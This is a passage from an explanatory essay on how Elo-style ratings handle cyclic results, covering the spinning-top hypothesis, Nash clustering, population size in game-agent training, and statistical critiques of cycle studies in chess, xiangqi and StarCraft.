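Tang and colleagues found that the schedule can reverse a ranking even when results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which guarantees the right order if all pairs play equally often. In their example, five players are numbered from best to worst. Player 1 beats everyone 99% of the time, players 2 and 3 each beat player 5 99% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time. Only four of the ten possible pairings take place, all equally often.

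| Player | Opponents and win rates | Final rating, relative to player 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 (99%) | 952 |
| 2 | Player 1 (1%), player 4 (70%) | 154 |
| 3 | Player 5 (99%) | 798 |
| 4 | Player 2 (30%), player 5 (51%) | 7 |
| 5 | Player 3 (1%), player 4 (49%) | 0 |

Player 3 only plays player 5, the weakest player, and finishes rated 644 points above player 2. The ratings imply a 98% chance that player 3 would beat player 2, but the true chance is 40%. Player 2 would beat player 5 as often as player 3 does, but players 2 and 5 never meet.

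Confidence intervals may not reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule, calculated an interval for each rating, and found that even players whose intervals were clearly separate could be in the wrong order. The intervals measure how much the ratings might change if the same pairings were played again, so they don't include the error caused by the pairings themselves.

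This schedule is an extreme case, and a league can avoid the problem by choosing opponents at random. Tang and colleagues proved that with random pairings and enough games, the Elo ranking matches the ranking by average win rate. This holds even if some players play far more often than others, as long as the chance of two players meeting depends only on how active each one is.

Organisers and websites often match people with opponents of similar strength. Tang and colleagues found that the correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.57 for Scrabble, 0.40 for online chess and 0.19 for professional tennis. Such matching makes for better games, but it also produces more of the close pairings in which a cyclic effect changes the result most. In addition, current ratings influence future pairings, which then affect the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues proved their result only for fixed pairing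 probabilities, and they cite other research from 2024 in which ratings did not always settle when the pairings depended on them.

### How well Elo predicts in practice

Elo is simple to run, since each update needs only two ratings and a result. It also needs little data. The online chess dataset that Tang and colleagues used has 184,920 players and 11.6 million games, but those players form about 17 billion possible pairs. More than 99.9% of the pairs therefore have no games in the dataset, and a method that relies only on each pair's own record cannot predict their results.

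Tang and colleagues tested the Elo formula on most of their datasets by fitting ratings to a random half of the games and checking whether those ratings could improve a new fit to the other half. If the formula were right, the first half's ratings would add nothing. But a test on millions of games will detect even a slight misfit, so the formula's failure doesn't show that its predictions are far off.

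Tang and colleagues tested the predictions themselves by going through the games in order and using each method to estimate a probability before each result. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693. The table compares Elo with TrueSkill, which also uses one main number per player but tracks the uncertainty in that number, and with two methods that can represent cycles.

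| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Several numbers per player | Separate record for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not reported |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

The methods that allow cycles did best only on Hearthstone, a card game where the "players" were 27 deck types with thousands of games each. On Go, rating each player with several numbers beat plain Elo but not TrueSkill. On tennis and StarCraft, keeping a separate record for each pair was barely better than tossing a coin.

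Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a method's total error into two parts. The first is the error that would remain with the best possible settings, chosen after seeing all the games. The second, called regret, is the extra error from having to learn those settings as the games are played. A more flexible method has less of the first kind of error but more to learn. For Elo, if K shrinks at a suitable rate, the average regret per game is at most a constant times the square root of the number of players divided by the number of games.

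Elo is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best fixed set of single-number ratings, even if its formula is wrong, the players change, or someone picks the pairings to make it do badly. In rock-paper-scissors, the best such set predicts 50% for every matchup, so Elo can meet this guarantee without predicting better than a coin flip.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the flexible methods usually needed about 1,000 games per player in the dataset before they matched Elo. When the researchers kept only the 480 most active Go players, the method with several numbers per player predicted better than Elo. They also generated short and long records from the same win-rate tables, and the number of games mainly determined how the methods compared. In simulations where players' strengths changed over time and opponents had similar ratings, Elo still did reasonably well, while the more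 flexible method became much worse.

This helps to explain why other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions about Elo. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in each win-rate table for a collection of games, and found that their own method, which allows for cycles, predicted the hidden entries better than Elo on average. Tang and colleagues object that such tables contain a win rate for every pair, whereas real records consist of single wins and losses, with most pairs missing. The test by Bertrand and colleagues shows which method describes a game better when there is plenty of data, but it is weaker evidence about a chess site where most players have never played each other.

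Lack of data can't be the whole explanation. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) compared a model that allows cycles with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo. They used professional StarCraft II matches from 2010 to 2016, in which only 1.9% of player pairs had met, and men's professional tennis matches from 2000 to 2018, in which 6.4% had. They set aside 30% of the matches and counted how often each model picked the winner in those matches.

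| | Model that allows cycles | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Tennis | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The more flexible model lost 0.6 percentage points on tennis and gained 5.3 on StarCraft II, so it looks like the safer choice when a forecaster doesn't know whether a game has cycles.

The StarCraft result is the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found. Both teams took their matches from the same website but tested their models differently. Lee and Chen mixed earlier and later matches in both the training and test data, so their model could use matches played after the ones it had to predict. Tang and colleagues predicted each game only from earlier ones, which is harder and closer to how people use ratings. Lee and Chen also removed players who had won or lost all their games, and they limited the complexity of the fitted win rates, choosing the limit that worked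 best on a separate set of matches. That limit may account for some of the gain, because it also helps prevent extreme estimates for players with few games.

Okahara and colleagues argue that the misfit does real harm and is most severe when the data consist only of wins and losses. This is true of most of the records on which Tang and colleagues found that one number per player predicts best. The two positions are partly compatible, because a method can have the lowest average error and still be badly wrong about particular pairs of players. Elo ratings are therefore reasonable for forecasting many ordinary games, but they are weaker evidence about which of two closely rated players would win a match.

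## The spinning-top picture of games

Elo ratings are most likely to pick the wrong winner when closely matched players beat one another in cycles, so it helps to know where in a game the cycles are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that games people enjoy have many cycles among strategies of middling strength and few among the best and the worst.

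The name comes from picturing a game's strategies stacked by strength, with the strongest at the top. The stack is wide at heights where there is a lot of cycling and narrow where there is little. A game without cycles would be a thin vertical line, and rock-paper-scissors, whose three hands are equally strong, would be a flat disc. The games in the hypothesis are shaped like the toy, with a point at the bottom, a bulge in the middle and a narrower section towards the top. If this is right, a single rating should order champions more reliably than it orders average players.

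### Why enjoyable games might have this shape

Czarnecki and colleagues start from the reasons people keep playing a game. Players who practise want to improve and start beating less experienced opponents, which is possible only if some strategies are broadly stronger than others. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't allow this kind of progress, and people rarely play it to find out who is more skilled. Players also like a choice of styles. A chess opening can work well against some openings and badly against others without being better overall, so players of the same standard can have lopsided records against particular opponents.

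A long range of strengths with several styles at each level would make the stack tall and wide. Czarnecki and colleagues explain the narrow top by adding that style matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. The bottom is narrow because very few strategies for losing can lose to everybody, since two players who are both trying to lose can't both succeed. Trying to lose is the same as trying to win with the scoring reversed, so one would expect the bottom to resemble the top, although in many games losing is easier than winning.

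This reasoning is more convincing about the bulge than about the narrow top. People may want progress and variety, but that doesn't mean variety runs out among experts, and a game whose champions had several competing styles might be even more enjoyable. The hypothesis is also only that enjoyable two-player games have this shape, not that every game with this shape is enjoyable. It doesn't extend to markets, negotiations or other contests that nobody designed as games.

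### Why games with many moves have very long cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that cycles can be extremely long in any game that lasts enough moves. Their proof constructs strategies whose early moves serve as a code.

Suppose each player begins with two moves that don't affect the result and has two options each time. A player can then send one of four messages, which amounts to two bits of information. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. The construction has four steps:

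1. Write down any table of results for 2^n strategies, with a win, a draw or a loss for each pair.
2. Number the strategies, and have each one spell out its number in its early moves.
3. Once both numbers are on the board, have each strategy look up the result for that pair in the table.
4. Have both strategies play the moves that lead to that result. If several sequences of moves would do, both take the one that comes first in an agreed order.

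The loser cooperates, so the winner doesn't need to outplay anybody. With four strategies, the table might have 2 beating 1, 3 beating 2, 4 beating 3 and 1 beating 4, which is a cycle of four. Each additional bit doubles both the number of strategies and the length of the longest cycle the construction can produce.

Czarnecki and colleagues calculated that Tic-Tac-Toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, any 47-by-47 table of results describes some set of 47 Tic-Tac-Toe strategies, including a table in which all 47 form a cycle. For Go, they considered a player who fills 180 of the board's 361 points. There are 180! possible orders, enough for about 1,094 bits, which they rounded down to 1,000. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. For ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft II, they estimated at least 36,000 bits.

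All these figures are minimums. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative, because the only move decides the result, but it still has a cycle of three.

The strategies in the proof are contrived. Nobody plays Go by spelling out a serial number with the opening moves and then losing on purpose if the opponent's number requires it. Against an opponent trying to win, such a strategy would usually lose because it wastes its opening moves, though it would do better than a strategy that tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore place these strategies in the thick middle of the spinning top and accept that people are unlikely to use them.

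They also acknowledge that long cycles don't establish the spinning-top shape. The theorem doesn't show how strong the strategies in a cycle are, or whether there are fewer cycles among stronger strategies. Because the construction works for any table, it also produces 2^1000 Go strategies that can be ranked from best to worst without any cycles.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), published the referees' reports on the paper. One referee objected that almost any game with several moves would have long cycles, including a game with random results, which nobody would want to play. Long cycles therefore can't distinguish enjoyable games from others.

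### Layers and Nash clusters

Looking for the spinning-top shape in a real game requires sorting strategies by strength even when some of them form cycles. The simplest way is to divide them into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, which keeps each cycle within a single layer. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game a layered game of skill if, from top to bottom, the layers never shrink before the largest one and never grow after it.

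Any game fits this definition if all its strategies go into a single layer, but then the layers don't help rank them. A transitive game without draws has a separate layer for each strategy. Most real games don't divide neatly, because a single upset can force two layers to merge.

Nash clustering is less strict. One finds the Nash equilibrium of the whole table, puts the strategies it uses into the first cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. The following table shows, for six strategies, the probability that the one on the left beats the one at the top.

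| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A beats every other strategy, so the equilibrium is to play A every time, and A is the first cluster. Once A is removed, no strategy beats all the others. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, which suggests mixing the three equally. Against B, this mixture scores (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, and it also scores 0.5 against C and against D. Against E it scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and against F it scores 1. Nothing beats it on average, so B, C and D form the second cluster. Of the two strategies left, E beats F, so E is the third cluster and F is the fourth. The cluster sizes are 1, 3, 1 and 1, which form a small spinning-top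 shape.

E beats B, although E is in a lower cluster. With strict layers, this upset would put B, C, D and E in one layer between A and F. B and E also have two wins each, so a ranking by total wins would tie them.

A higher cluster is guaranteed to score at least 50% against a lower one only as a group, when each side plays the best mixture it can make from its own cluster. In the example, the second cluster can always beat E by playing C or D. The guarantee holds because nothing left in the table can beat the equilibrium that defines a cluster, and all the lower clusters are still in the table when the cluster is defined.

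When a table has several equilibria, Czarnecki and colleagues choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, to make the clustering unique. As a result, a large cluster doesn't always mean a lot of cycling. For example, an exact clone of B would increase the second cluster from three strategies to four without adding a new style. In the full game of Tic-Tac-Toe, every strategy that never loses belongs to the top cluster, but these strategies only draw with one another and form no cycles.

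### The nine-game experiment

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3-by-3 board and StarCraft II. For the board games, they generated agents with alpha-beta search, which examines moves and replies to a chosen depth, and Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves in simulated games. Searching deeper or running more simulations made an agent stronger, and changing the random seed made agents of similar strength play differently. They also included alpha-beta agents designed to lose.

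This gave about 1,000 agents per game. Czarnecki and colleagues estimated the result of every pairing, removed duplicates, sorted the remaining agents into Nash clusters and plotted the size of each cluster against its strength. In all nine games, they found the largest clusters at medium strength and smaller ones towards the weakest and strongest ends. In 3-by-3 Go, even the top cluster contained more than one agent, and they attributed this to symmetries in the rules.

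Several games from game theory had other shapes. In Blotto, players divide a fixed number of troops among battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. Sending 5, 3 and 2 troops to three fields is no better in general than sending 2, 5 and 3, but an opponent who can predict the order can exploit it. A player has to use all possible orders equally often to be unbeatable. The clusters in Blotto kept growing with strength, so its shape was widest near the top. The disc game, an artificial example of pure cycling, didn't look like a spinning top either, nor did a game with purely additive results.

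These contrasts show that Nash clustering doesn't produce a spinning top from every table. But Blotto and the disc game are decided in a single step, so they differ from chess or Go in more than how enjoyable they are. A NeurIPS referee asked for a test on random games with many moves. If those games also formed a spinning top, people's taste in games could not explain the shape.

Other researchers have since applied Nash clustering to chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). Both *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023) report a spinning-top shape.

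### Why the size of a training population matters

Developers often train a game-playing program by having each new version learn to beat the previous one. In a game with cycles, this can go on forever without progress. Suppose a learner starts with F in the six-strategy table and always moves to the weakest strategy that beats its current one, judging strength by total wins. It might go from F to E, D, C, B and then back to E. Strategy A beats all of these, but the learner never chooses it because a weaker strategy that beats the current one is always available.

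The learner can escape by keeping several opponents. If the next strategy has to beat B, C and D, only A qualifies. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in general, if a population includes every member of a Nash cluster, any strategy that beats the whole population belongs to a higher cluster. A strategy from the same cluster or a lower one was included when that cluster's equilibrium was calculated, so if it beat every member of the cluster, it would also beat the equilibrium, which is impossible.

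"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves a similar result for layered games. The learner can discard its oldest opponent each time it adds a new one and still be certain to progress, as long as its population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. Each new strategy has to beat every strategy still in the population, so it can't repeat any of them or come from a lower layer. The current layer eventually runs out of new strategies, and the learner has to move up.

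Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training on their sampled agents. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. When several agents qualified, they chose the weakest, so that strong agents in the sample wouldn't make progress look too easy. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Larger ones improved before getting stuck. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the best agents in almost every experiment. In the disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling, while in the additive game a population of one was enough to avoid it.

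*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) reviews results on the most basic mathematical models of evolving populations in two-player zero-sum games. In these models, populations keep circling and never settle at an equilibrium unless one strategy dominates all the others. If the strongest level of a game contains only a few strategies, as the spinning-top hypothesis implies, training has a much easier target.

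Developers still can't use the simulations to choose a population size. The critical size depends on how wide the game is at its widest part, and measuring that would require searching the whole game, which would be enough to calculate perfect play directly. The simulated learner also looked up its next agent in a finished table, whereas a real learner has to discover strategies that beat its opponents. The best agent in the simulations was only the best of about 1,000 and may be far from the best possible.

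Czarnecki and colleagues also suggest that programs that search ahead, or that begin by imitating people, start high enough on the spinning top to avoid most of the cycles. This might explain why DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself, while its StarCraft program AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents. They didn't test the suggestion. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its new perspective but called it borderline, partly because it didn't use its findings to improve any training method.

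### How much the sampled agents can show

Czarnecki and colleagues count more than 10^567 Tic-Tac-Toe strategies that behave differently. The 1,000 agents in the sample came from two kinds of search algorithm, and their designers chose how strong to make them. A random sample of that size could have given a good picture of the typical strategies, just as an opinion poll can describe a large country.

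This method of sampling could narrow the top by itself. An agent that searches deeply will often find the same best move whatever its random seed, so many of the strongest agents may play identically. Czarnecki and colleagues removed such duplicates. Weaker agents' moves depend more on chance, so changing the seed is more likely to produce a different agent. The sample could therefore contain few strong strategies and many middling ones even if the game had many strong strategies that these algorithms never find.

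The agents that try to lose also affect the picture. The paper's supplement lists 2,000 agents, 900 of which try to lose. An agent that beat all 900 and half of the other 1,100 would win 72.5% of its games, although it would be average among the agents that try to win. Which agents count as "middling" therefore depends on how many in the sample try to lose. Another NeurIPS referee doubted the value of these agents, since nobody would design one for actual use, and suggested that random play might be a more natural lower limit. Without agents that try to lose, Czarnecki and colleagues' own argument leads to a cone with a wide base.

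The StarCraft II strategies came from AlphaStar's training, which was designed to find strong agents and agents that could exploit them, not to cover every level of play evenly.

The bulge may also be a statistical effect. The referee who raised the problem of long cycles pointed out that in a table of random results, most agents would win about half their games and very few would win nearly all or nearly none. But chance alone can't produce a tall spinning top, because if 1,000 agents settled every pairing by tossing a coin, nearly all of them would win between 45% and 55% of their games.

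Random tables with a range of strengths are harder to dismiss. The supplement includes tables that combine a random strength for each strategy with random effects for each pairing, and these have the spinning-top shape. Most strategies in such a table are close to average and have many rivals of similar strength with which to form cycles, while the few at the top have hardly any. The clusters can therefore shrink towards the top even if style matters as much there as elsewhere.

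Czarnecki and colleagues argued that style matters less among strong players. Cluster sizes are not a direct test of this, because they also depend on how many agents there are at each skill level. A better test would take equal numbers of agents from each level and compare how much of their results is cyclic.

Other researchers have sometimes treated the hypothesis as an established fact. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, for example, Vadori and Savani (2023) cite the paper as having shown that the spinning-top shape fits many of the games people actually play. The experiment showed only that the shape appears among particular samples of computer agents, mostly in small board games.

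### Why similar competitors form hierarchies

Hierarchies are also common in contests that weren't designed for fun. Many animals have stable dominance orders, and voters' collective preferences rarely form cycles. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, cite a review of 265 elections in which about 10% had no candidate who would have beaten every other head to head, and most of those had small electorates. Their explanation is that competitors who resemble one another tend to form a hierarchy, even in a game that allows many cycles.

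If results depend smoothly on competitors' traits, such as speed, experience or the settings of a program, the relationship is nearly a straight line over a small enough range. When one competitor's advantage over another is a straight-line function of their traits, and swapping the two only reverses its sign, the advantage must equal the difference between their ratings. Results among very similar competitors are therefore almost additive, meaning that A's advantage over C is close to A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. Cycles come from the curved part of the relationship, mainly from one competitor's traits interacting with different traits of the opponent. The curved part shrinks faster than the straight part as competitors become more alike.

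For example, suppose that competitors have two traits, and that the log-odds of one beating another are

0.2 × (own first trait − opponent's first trait) + (own first trait × opponent's second trait − own second trait × opponent's first trait).

Let A have traits 1 and 0, B have 0 and 1, and C have −1 and −1. In a second group, whose members are more similar to one another, every trait is a tenth as large. The table splits the log-odds for each group into a rating part and a cyclic part.

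| Pairing | Diverse: rating part | Diverse: cyclic part | Diverse: total | Similar: rating part | Similar: cyclic part | Similar: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| B against C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C against A | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

In the diverse group, A is the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A, which forms a cycle. In the similar group, the rating part is ten times smaller but the cyclic part is a hundred times smaller, so A is now the favourite against C and the order A, B, C holds. The cyclic share, measured by squared log-odds, falls from 93% to 11%, even though both groups play by the same rules.

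Earlier work by Strang and colleagues relates the size of the cyclic part to how consistent competitors are. Suppose we pick a competitor at random and compare its results against two random opponents. If results are additive, the correlation between them is 0.5, because half of the variation in each result comes from the competitor and half from the opponent. If the correlation is 0, doing well against one opponent doesn't help predict the result against the other, and the cyclic part is as large as it can be on average. In a complete table of ten competitors, a correlation of 0.4 implies an expected cyclic share of about 16%. Cebra and Strang proved that the correlation normally approaches 0.5 as competitors become more alike.

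Training and evolution often make competitors more alike, because the successful ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves. Cebra and Strang (2024) simulated this process in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*. In one experiment with randomly generated games, the first competitors' results were entirely cyclic. By the end, the population had become so uniform that the cyclic share was only 6%. Cycles survived when the copies differed a lot from the originals. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the cyclic share settled at about 10%, but it stayed near 40% when the changes between generations were ten times larger.

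Similarity could also explain the narrow top in the nine-game experiment, where the strongest agents may have formed a hierarchy because they used the same search methods and probably chose many of the same moves. Under the spinning-top hypothesis, the narrow top comes from the game, whereas Cebra and Strang attribute hierarchies to who is playing. Both could be right, since a difficult game may have few good ways to play, which would make strong players similar.

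Cebra and Strang's theory doesn't explain hierarchies among very different competitors, or in games where a small change in a trait can reverse a result. It also assumes that who competes against whom doesn't depend on the competitors' traits, which is often untrue among animals and on websites that match players by rating.

Even when results are smooth, cycles can survive however similar the competitors become if the population gathers around an equilibrium at which no small change in any trait helps. The straight-line part of the relationship between traits and results vanishes there, so the rating part shrinks as fast as the cyclic part. This can happen when the best way to play is a mixture of strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The theory therefore allows cycles among nearly perfect players, where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts very few.

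Strong players with very different styles would be a good test of the spinning-top hypothesis. They should seldom form cycles if the hypothesis is right, but could easily do so if similarity is what prevents cycles. Cebra and Strang point out that the Go programs DeepMind trained to win can be ranked, while other researchers trained Go agents to explore many ways of playing and got a highly cyclic group. This is evidence against the hypothesis only if those varied agents were strong, because the hypothesis allows any number of cycles among middling players.

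## Cycles among people and programs that compete

Whether a rating misleads a chess site or a basketball league depends on how common cycles are among the competitors who play each other, not among all possible strategies. Researchers have to estimate how common these cycles are from a limited number of games, and luck creates cycles in almost any set of results.

### Cycles that arise by chance

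Suppose three equally good players each play the others once, without draws. Their games can turn out in eight equally likely ways, and two of these are cycles, in which either A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or all three results are reversed. A quarter of such groups will therefore form cycles by luck alone. A league of 30 equal teams that all play one another once has 4,060 groups of three, and about 1,015 of them will form cycles.

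Luck also produces cycles when some players are better than others. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) considers players with a true order from best to worst, where the better player wins each game with the same probability p. For players A, B and C in that order, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is p × p × (1 − p). The chance of the opposite cycle is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The total chance of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p).

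| Chance that the better player wins | Share of triples that form cycles |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 9% |
| 1.00 | 0% |

A league in which the better team wins 60% of the time has a perfect ranking, but a single round-robin will contain almost as many cycles as one decided by coin tosses.

In 1940, Kendall and Smith proposed measuring the consistency of a set of results by comparing the number of three-way cycles with the largest number possible. For 30 players the maximum is 1,120, and deciding every game by coin toss produces about 91% of that on average.

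A count of three-way cycles therefore can't show whether they come from luck or from a real rock-paper-scissors pattern. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya give an example in which each player is randomly assigned to one of three groups: rock, paper or scissors. Rock players always beat scissors players, scissors players always beat paper players, and paper players always beat rock players, while players in the same group are evenly matched. On average a quarter of all triples are cycles, the same share as when all players are equal. Groups of four players are more informative. If every game is a coin toss, on average three eighths of these groups contain no cycle, and in a large field no other set of win probabilities gives that share. When the same players meet repeatedly, a simpler check is whether a cycle keeps recurring, as a real one should and a lucky one usually won't.

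### A spinning top in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the spinning-top shape among human players in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. The simulated nine-game experiment had used only computer agents, and a chess program limited to a weak player's strength doesn't play much like a weak human player.

The researchers collected more than a billion games from two chess servers, Lichess and FICS, but analysed only a sample. They took 120,000 Lichess games from each month because January 2013, the first month in the database, had only slightly more. Each year's results are therefore based on about 1.44 million Lichess games. They analysed FICS games from 2019 separately.

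To keep the table manageable, they divided the rating scale into bins and treated all the players in a bin as a single strategy. For each pair of bins, they calculated the average score when the first bin played white and when the second did, then averaged the two to cancel out the advantage of moving first. If the sample had no games for a pair with one of the bins playing white, they used the score that the Elo formula predicts for the midpoints of the two bins.

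They then sorted the bins into Nash clusters and counted the three-way cycles that passed through each bin. Cluster size and cycle count both peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and fell towards either end. The same pattern appeared in every year from 2013 to 2020 and in the FICS games. When they repeated the training simulation of Czarnecki and colleagues on these tables, populations of 50 or more bins reached the top of the scale.

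Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles help explain why many people get stuck around 1500 or 1600. A player at that level faces many styles that could counter their own, so they might improve by learning a wider range of openings. The evidence is that players complain on chess forums about being stuck at these ratings, and that most games in the sample involve players rated between 1300 and 1700. But a level with more players will produce more complaints even if progress is no harder there. Testing the idea would require following individual players and measuring how quickly they improve at each rating.

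### Problems with using rating bins

Averaging over thousands of players in rating bins can hide the kind of cycle that the study set out to find, because players in the same bin can have different styles. Suppose three styles beat one another in a circle, and a third of the players in every bin use each style. The wins and losses between styles would cancel out, so any two neighbouring bins would score about 50% against each other. The table would show no sign of the cycle, although it would affect most games.

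The cycles that do appear between bins are more likely to come from chance than from style. For three neighbouring bins to form a real cycle, players rated around 1516 would have to beat those around 1508, who would have to beat those around 1500, who would have to beat those around 1516. But players got these ratings by winning and losing games, so a higher bin should nearly always have the better true win rate.

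The probability that a cycle will appear by chance depends on the width of the bins and the number of games between them. The paper doesn't state how many bins there were, but the largest Nash clusters contained about 50, so the bins must have been narrow. If 50 bins covered the range from 1300 to 1700, each would be 8 points wide, and a player would have only a 51% chance of beating someone in the bin below. The next table gives the probability that the results for three neighbouring bins will form a cycle even if the Elo formula is exactly right and there are no real cycles.

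| Width of each bin | 100 games per pair | 1,000 games per pair | 10,000 games per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 23% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 25 points | 9% | 0.01% | almost 0% |

Fifty bins make 1,225 pairs. Even if all 1.44 million games in a year's Lichess sample were between players in those bins, each pair would average fewer than 1,200 games. Players in nearby bins would meet more often, but many of the games involve players outside the range. With bins this narrow, chance could easily produce many cycles in the middle of the scale.

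Filling gaps with Elo predictions could also narrow the two ends. In a table of only Elo predictions, every bin beats all the bins below it, so there are no cycles and each Nash cluster contains a single bin. The highest and lowest ratings have the fewest games, so more of their results must come from the formula. A mixture of predictions at the ends and noisy results in the middle would look like a spinning top that is widest where most of the games are, which is also where the observed peak is.

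Small samples can also have the opposite effect. A pair of bins with only one or two recorded games gets an extreme score, and an upset in such a pair can create cycles that the formula would not. If many pairs near the ends had only a few games each, luck would widen the ends. Determining which effect is stronger would require the number of games for each pair.

Sanjaya and colleagues regard the agreement between years as strong support for their conclusion. But the errors from binning and filling would also recur from year to year, since each year's sample has the same number of Lichess games, most from the same range of ratings.

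They found a similar shape when they arranged the bins by win rate instead of rating, but part of this follows from arithmetic. Each three-way cycle through a bin includes one opponent the bin beats and one it loses to. A bin that beats 50 others and loses to 50 can belong to as many as 50 × 50 = 2,500 cycles, while one that beats 90 and loses to 10 can belong to at most 900. Bins near the middle are therefore likely to belong to the most cycles.

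One could settle the matter by repeating the analysis on simulated games, keeping the same number of games for each pair of bins but drawing every result at random from the Elo formula. If the simulation produced a bulge of the same size, the original bulge would not be evidence of cycles. The paper reports no such check, and until someone runs one, the study is weak evidence about how often human chess players form cycles.

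### Xiangqi players and programs

*JiangJun* applies the same method to xiangqi, using just over 10,000 games between people on the website PlayOK. It again fills empty pairs with Elo predictions and finds the largest clusters at middling ratings. It also finds the most three-way cycles among bins that won between 40% and 60% of their match-ups, but the maximum possible number of cycles is highest there anyway. The sample is less than a hundredth the size of one year's Lichess sample. If there were 50 bins, each pair would have about eight games on average, so chance is a more serious problem here than in the chess study.

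The same researchers trained a xiangqi program by having it play against itself, and found a cycle among three successive versions. The win rates around the cycle were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63, from at least 100 games per pair. Each version is a fixed program, so a cycle among them would reflect how they play.

The weakest of the three results could easily be luck. If two evenly matched programs played 100 games without draws, a given one of them would win 54 or more about 24% of the time. The evidence that Elo ratings don't fit these versions is stronger. The log-odds of the three results add up to 1.18 around the cycle, whereas Elo ratings would make them add up to zero. With 100 games per pair, the total is more than three standard errors from zero. However, training produces many versions and therefore many possible triples, and the most striking triple will look more significant than one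 chosen in advance.

### Individual players in chess and StarCraft

Bertrand and colleagues avoided bins by giving each person a separate row. For chess, they used 4.7 million Lichess games played from August 2019 to May 2020 between one player rated at least 2400 and another rated at least 2200. For StarCraft II, they used 1.7 million tournament games among about 20,000 players.

They summarised each player with two numbers, strength and consistency. Consistency measures how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Depending on the results, the fitted numbers place all the players either in a single ranking or in one large cycle. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs who had met many times, and repeated the calculation with different minimums.

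The chess results fitted a single ranking when each pair had played at least 80 games, and came close with minimums of 60 and 70. The StarCraft results remained less transitive even with a minimum of 200. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that, at least in these data, both games are mainly transitive and chess is more so. This agrees with Lee and Chen's finding that a model that allows cycles improved predictions for StarCraft II but not for tennis.

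The difference may arise because StarCraft players choose one of three "races", each with its own units and buildings. A player may be good against one race and poor against another. Bertrand and colleagues combined each player's games with all races, so their analysis doesn't test this explanation.

The chess results became more transitive as the minimum rose, as one would expect if many of the apparent cycles were luck. But raising the minimum also changes the sample. Two people who play each other 80 times in ten months are probably regular partners, and may not be typical of strong players. Even 80 games are not enough to be sure who is better. If there are no draws, a player who wins 55% of games in the long run will still lose more than they win in about 16% of 80-game series.

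"Fully transitive" also describes only the main pattern that the two numbers capture. The part of the results that those numbers miss could contain smaller cycles. All the chess players were strong, so their results fit the spinning-top hypothesis but don't test its claim that average players form many cycles.

### Testing whether ratings fit

A league can test whether its results depart from additive ratings by more than would be expected by chance. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops a set of tests for this. The tests are for results expressed as numbers, such as winning margins, but the paper also describes a version for wins and losses.

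The basic test measures the size of the cyclic part, giving more weight to pairs that played more games. If the cyclic part is larger than chance would normally produce, the ratings don't fit the results.

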